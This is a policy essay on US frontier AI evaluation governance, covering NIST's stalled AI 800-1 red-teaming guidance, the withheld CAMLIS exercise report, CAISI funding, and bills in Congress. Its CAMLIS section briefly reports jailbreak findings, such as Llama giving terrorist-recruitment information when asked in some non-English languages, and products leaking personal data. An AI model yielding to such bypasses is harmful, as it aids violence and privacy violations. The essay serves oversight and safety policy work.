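The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would keep the scheme voluntary and the tests classified. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

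The proposal responds to the concern that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch its errors. It is based on FedRAMP, a programme in which independent assessors check the security of cloud services for the government. Candidates for the assessor role include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already do AI and cybersecurity work for the government. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

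These centres have secure facilities and staff who can handle classified material. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they depend on the government rather than on fees from the developers they would assess. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. This relationship is meant to let the centre give objective advice, but a centre that relies on the Defense Department for its budget has a reason to be lenient with the NSA, which is part of that department. It might readily report a broken test but hesitate to report that officials had held back a company's model for political reasons.

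The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but calls the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and facilities. This reasoning is stronger for cost than for time. If the NSA needed 20 days to test a model and a research centre needed 15, testing one after the other would take 35 days and exceed the order's limit. Testing at the same time would take 20 days, but the government would have to protect the model in two places. The Congressional Research Service already warns that sensitive information about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

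The centres could do less work by checking the benchmark before any model arrives. They could look for tasks that have no solution and assess whether the threshold matches a real danger, without delaying a release. They would then retest the models that scored close to the threshold, where an error is most likely to change the decision. They should also retest a few of the others at random to look for mistakes in the tests of models that scored far above or below it.

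Published criteria for partners would add little or no time to each review and could save time by reducing case-by-case negotiation. The Federation of American Scientists wants the criteria to describe what an organisation does. For example, NIST could accept organisations that run a power grid or maintain software that millions of computers use, provided they can keep an unreleased model secure. The security condition might exclude the rural hospitals and small utilities that most need help, unless a larger partner could run the model for them.

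## Why red-teaming guidance is slow to appear

The Biden administration ordered red-teaming guidelines in 2023. More than three years later, NIST has released two drafts of its main document on the subject, AI 800-1, but no final version. Secrecy doesn't explain the delay, because NIST has worked on the guidelines largely in public.

### The record since 2023

NIST first asked for advice. Ee and colleagues sent theirs on February 2, 2024, and NIST released several drafts on AI that spring. It published the first draft of AI 800-1 on July 26, the 270-day deadline. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the final version of AI 600-1, on the risks of generative AI, came out the same day. NIST could therefore finish a document by the deadline, but the one most concerned with frontier models was still a first draft.

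The dates in the table come mainly from NIST and from Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of technology rules.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| July 26, 2024 | NIST releases the first draft of AI 800-1 and the final AI 600-1 |
| September 9, 2024 | Comments on the first draft of AI 800-1 close |
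| October 24–26, 2024 | Red-teamers test four companies' products at the CAMLIS conference |
| January 15, 2025 | NIST releases the second draft of AI 800-1 |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes the order |
| March 15, 2025 | Comments on the second draft close |
| January 30, 2026 | NIST releases a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks |
| Early 2026 | NIST publishes AI 800-3, on statistics, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI after release |
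| March 31, 2026 | Comments on AI 800-2 close |
| August 7, 2026 | NIST announces a draft of AI 200-2, on designing assessments |
| November 9, 2026 | NIST releases a draft of a new edition of its guide to attacks on AI |
| November 24, 2026 | NIST announces draft guidance on human uplift studies |

NIST took about four months to produce a second draft of AI 800-1 after the first round of comments closed. Nearly 21 months have passed since the second round closed, and neither AI 800-1 nor AI 800-2 appears to have a final version.

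It is hard to tell whether anyone is still working on AI 800-1. NIST (2026) included both versions in a list of current drafts in March, but the same list included a 2021 draft on bias in AI that NIST had finalised in 2022. NIST's slides for its advisory committee that month don't mention AI 800-1, although they cover AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, as well as upcoming guidelines on securing agents and on "anti-distillation", which means stopping others from copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs.

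### The CAMLIS exercise

While NIST was revising the first draft, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, in Arlington, Virginia. The organisers' paper, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, refers only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". WIRED investigated the exercise in August 2025. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises WIRED's findings, describes the exercise as part of NIST's ARIA programme.

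Four companies volunteered products as targets: Meta's Llama model, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco. Company representatives attended. The organisers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the online ARIA pilot and divided them into two teams. The Decoder reports a higher figure, about 40 researchers.

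The red-teamers tried to make the products misbehave in six categories of risk taken from AI 600-1, and they judged whether the document was useful in practice. Few guidance documents get such a trial, but this trial came three months after NIST had published the final version.

The teams found 139 new ways to get around the products' safeguards. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when the teams asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products revealed personal data or helped with cyberattacks.

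The participants also found some of NIST's categories too vague to use. Suppose a video avatar confidently reads out a false medical claim. One tester might record a "confabulation", NIST's term for a false statement that a model presents as fact, while another might record a threat to "information integrity". If each category has its own target for the number of failures, the product could pass or fail depending on which category the tester chose.

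The participants wrote a report, but the government never published it. One of them confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website. The participant noted that the date was January 2025 and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions".

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One participant suspected that officials objected to topics related to diversity. Another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

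These accounts are anonymous and differ on the details, but a political motive fits the timing. NIST was still publishing on AI security in January 2025, when it released the second draft of AI 800-1 and the results of experiments on hijacking AI agents. The CAMLIS report was more politically sensitive because AI 600-1 covers harmful bias and false information. Six months later, in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main AI risk framework, which AI 600-1 accompanies.

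Officials may also have been wary of the companies' reaction. NIST published a report on the ARIA pilot in 2025, but that pilot used harmless substitutes such as television spoilers. The CAMLIS report would have described dangerous answers from named companies' products, and possibly attacks that still worked. That could justify removing some details, but hardly justifies withholding the criticism of NIST's categories, which would have been useful to everyone else working with AI 600-1.

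### Politics and public comment

Revoking the 2023 order ended NIST's assignment to write red-teaming guidelines but did not immediately stop the work. NIST kept the consultation on AI 800-1 open for almost two more months, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sent comments on March 14, 2025. NIST also had other grounds for continuing, since the second draft cited a presidential memorandum that directed its AI Safety Institute to issue guidance for developers on testing and managing the risks of powerful models.

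A change in priorities explains the delay better than the loss of a legal mandate. Since its mission changed in June 2025, CAISI has kept writing guidelines, but it has put newer subjects ahead of a document it inherited from the previous administration.

Leadership changes at CAISI may have delayed AI 800-2, on which comments had closed in spring 2026, but they can't explain why AI 800-1 stalled a year earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July 2026, three months after taking over, and that the director of NIST took charge temporarily. An official said the government had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* calls his departure the centre's second leadership change in three months.

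Public comment is a much smaller cause of delay. By Digital Policy Alert's dates, the two comment periods on AI 800-1 lasted 91 days in total, about a tenth of the time since NIST released the first draft. Staff then had to read the responses, but they dealt with the first round in the four months before the second draft. Skipping the second consultation would have saved two months, but NIST would have lost advice on new appendices that few outsiders had seen.

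### Staff and money

In 2024, Helen Toner of Georgetown University called NIST "notoriously underfunded, understaffed" in Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*. She described its work to meet the White House's deadlines as "really quite heroic".

The testing centre's basic budget hasn't grown since then. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, and puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. The table compares these figures with the funding that officials, lawmakers and IFP have proposed.

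| Funding for CAISI | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Available in fiscal 2026, including the loan | About $15 million |
| H.R. 9363, a House bill, for 2027–2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited version of the centre | $26 million |
| The administration's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all the centre's assigned tasks | $84 million |
| The bill's sponsor's estimate of what it needs | Close to $100 million |

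CAISI doesn't seem to publish its headcount. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power. IFP puts the cost of developing evaluations and standards alone at $24.6 million, well above the centre's entire budget. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, it would spend $850 million.

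The rest of NIST had little staff or money to spare. Fortune (2025) reported in February that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that NIST's core research funding fell by about $13 million in fiscal 2026, to $844 million. The White House had asked for a deeper cut, to $707 million. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations urged Congress to give NIST and CAISI more funding (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

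More money would not immediately solve the problem, because the centre also has trouble hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to join the government for limited "tours of duty". This would bring in people with recent experience of frontier models, but someone who stays for a year may leave before a document is final.

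A staff shortage explains why NIST works slowly, but not why it finishes some documents and not others. CAISI's predecessor had the same appropriation in 2024, when NIST released the first draft on time. The centre's workload has grown a great deal since then, and its small team has to leave some work unfinished. Besides evaluating models, staff have to deal with public submissions, and one request for information on AI agent security drew about 400.

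### Unsettled science and fast-moving models

Red-teaming is harder to standardise than most kinds of testing. NIST calls AI security evaluations "a continuously moving target", because attackers can try an enormous range of wordings and nobody fully understands why some attacks work on several models. Singh and colleagues describe disagreement over more basic matters, such as when to red-team, who should take part and what to do with the results.

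Benchmark tests are easier to repeat than red-teaming exercises, which helps to explain why NIST published advice on benchmarks first. An evaluator can run the same 500 questions twice and study why the scores differ, but human attackers learn from their first attempt.

But agencies can publish guidance before the science is settled. In announcing AI 800-2, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge", called its advice preliminary, and asked readers which practices were established and which were new. It could label red-teaming advice as preliminary too. The Japan AI Safety Institute published its red-teaming guide in September 2024. That guide covers complete products, which are easier to write about than the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, but the science was no more settled in Japan.

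NIST has also finished other work on AI quickly. It held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants on May 14, 2026, and announced the final report on November 2 (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). Recommending what companies should do is harder than recording what participants think, but the government has made recommendations too. In October 2026, NIST's testing centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

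AI also develops so quickly that a draft can be out of date before its authors have read the comments. When NIST was writing the first version of AI 800-1, for example, many testers were still focused mainly on chatbots. Commenters wanted more on agents, and by the time NIST had added some, companies were giving agents access to more tools.

Much of AI 800-1 still applies. A developer still needs to decide which attacker it is worried about, give its red team a clear goal, and record the team's hours and access. Revising the technical appendices often would be a better response to the rapid pace of change than leaving the whole document as a draft. Meanwhile, developers who use the draft are relying on text from January 2025.

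### Attackers and developers

Fear of helping attackers has affected what the government publishes about particular models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

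In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the National Security Agency's role in testing, but argued that open findings help other researchers. He also said CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown American businesses which models to avoid. It is unclear whether officials have lifted the pause. The pause evidently didn't cover all guidance, because NIST announced its draft on uplift studies in November.

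Publishing guidance is also much less risky than publishing test results. An attacker gains almost nothing from reading that a red team should record its hours or have full knowledge of the filters. A detailed list of the laboratory steps that testers should ask a model about would be more useful to someone planning a weapon. Most of AI 800-1 contains no such detail, and its appendices have been public since January 2025, so withholding a final version protects very little.

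Developers' reluctance to share information affects the quality of guidance more than its timing. Suppose CAISI's confidential tests of unreleased models show that red-teamers usually miss a serious flaw in 50 hours but usually find it in 300. NIST would need to publish some version of those figures to justify a minimum number of hours, and the companies might object even if it removed their names.

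NIST can still turn confidential experience into general advice. It says that AI 800-2 reflects CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations, and it published that draft without identifying what each contributed. There is no public evidence that developers blocked AI 800-1. SIIA, the software industry's trade association, signed the April letter asking for more money for NIST, and OpenAI called in June for a stronger CAISI. Companies may support CAISI and still prefer guidance without minimum requirements. But the CAMLIS case is a poor example of reluctance, because all four owners had applied to take part.

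### Faster drafts and replaceable parts

Changed priorities and a small staff cause more of the delay than consultation does, so speeding up drafting alone will have a limited effect. NIST's main attempt to speed up drafting is its "zero drafts" project, which began in March 2025. International standards usually start with a proposal from a small group of experts. For a zero draft, NIST instead writes an early text with comments from anyone who wants to contribute, then submits it to a private standards organisation, which can develop it into a voluntary standard.

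The first two topics were AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets. NIST (2025) published an outline of the testing document and asked for comments by September 12, 2025. It intended the document as a general framework to accompany ISO's standards on AI testing, not as a manual for red teams. By March 2026, a year after the project began, NIST had released outlines for both topics and listed the full drafts as the next step.

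Zero drafts have therefore not yet proved fast. They may be more useful as protection against political change. Once a standards organisation has adopted a text, a new president can't shelve it by giving NIST different priorities. But NIST loses control over the content, and the standards organisation needs time to reach agreement.

NIST already has a method for keeping a document current. It publishes its guide to attacks on machine learning in numbered editions. NIST (2025) covered attacks on AI systems, including chatbots. The new draft, NIST (2026), focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks on them. It is open for comment until December 18, 2026. If a hospital requires a supplier to follow the 2025 edition, it is clear which text applies, and the supplier doesn't have to change its tests as soon as a new edition appears.

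A "living document", which the publisher updates whenever necessary, is quicker still and suits security advice in particular. NIST (2026) announced in June that a mathematical proof, which extends Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI, supports a shift towards continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. But constant edits make it hard to compare two red-team reports that each follow "the current version". Dated editions avoid this problem, provided that NIST has enough staff to keep producing them.

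A stable core with replaceable annexes would suit AI 800-1 better than either method alone. NIST could finalise the parts on threat models, access, records and release decisions, and put attack techniques and minimum hours in annexes with their own dates. If researchers discovered a new way to plant instructions in calendar invitations, NIST would need to revise only one annex. Officials might put every difficult question in an annex and never publish it, so NIST should release the first annexes with the core, even if their figures are provisional.

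Some annexes, such as those with realistic test questions about pathogens, would need restricted circulation. NIST could share them with developers and outside testers who have a legitimate need and can store them securely. It should also publish each annex's subject, date and conditions for access. Without that information, a restricted annex could be as hard to examine as the framework the White House withheld in 2026.

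### Putting publication into law

Congress could make the guidance less dependent on each administration. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced in April, would give NIST's testing centre a basis in law and define AI red-teaming. The definition resembles the one from 2023 but leaves out discriminatory outputs. Under the bill, the centre's activities "may include" research to inform best practices on testing, including red-teaming, but the centre would not have to do this research, and it would be established only if Congress provided the money.

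Representative Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) has made more progress. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte proposed raising the centre's funding from $20 million a year to $100 million and removing a limit on how many technical experts it could hire, but he withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Committee records show that members did agree to an amendment on developing standards for AI agents. The committee's summary, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, says the bill supports voluntary standards and closer work with industry.

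H.R. 9363 might also make developers more willing to share information. According to *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a page from the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk, the bill would protect what they provide from public disclosure and from use by regulators. More sharing could give NIST better evidence for its guidance. But unless lawmakers define the protection narrowly, it could also give officials a new reason to withhold a report like the one from CAMLIS.

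Another House Science Committee proposal, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333), would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, with a national database. The red-teamers could have submitted their 139 findings to such a programme even if nobody published their report.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed a broader law that would put CAISI in charge of developing standards and voluntary guidance for AI models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and risk reports and hire a licensed auditor, who would report to CAISI. Auditors would need to know what adequate red-teaming looks like, so the law would press CAISI to finish its guidance. It would also override many state AI laws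 for three years, which makes it more controversial than a bill about NIST alone.

A law meant to speed up guidance should set a deadline for the final version, because the 270-day deadline in the 2023 order produced only a draft of AI 800-1. Congress could give NIST 12 months after comments close to publish a final version or explain publicly why it hasn't. For AI 800-1, that would have meant March 15, 2026. A strict deadline might encourage NIST to remove anything difficult, so the law should also list the subjects the guidance must cover, such as attackers' effort, access and reporting. Congress would also have to fund the work, or the centre would neglect its evaluations to meet the deadline.

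Results from publicly funded exercises need a separate rule, since an agency can finish its guidance on time and still withhold evidence that the guidance doesn't work. The rule could give agencies 180 days to publish a report that omits working attacks and describes what was left out. The CAMLIS report would then have been due in late April 2025. If an agency missed the deadline, its outside partner should have the right to publish a version without the dangerous details. Humane Intelligence, for example, could then have told other red teams which of NIST's categories were too vague.
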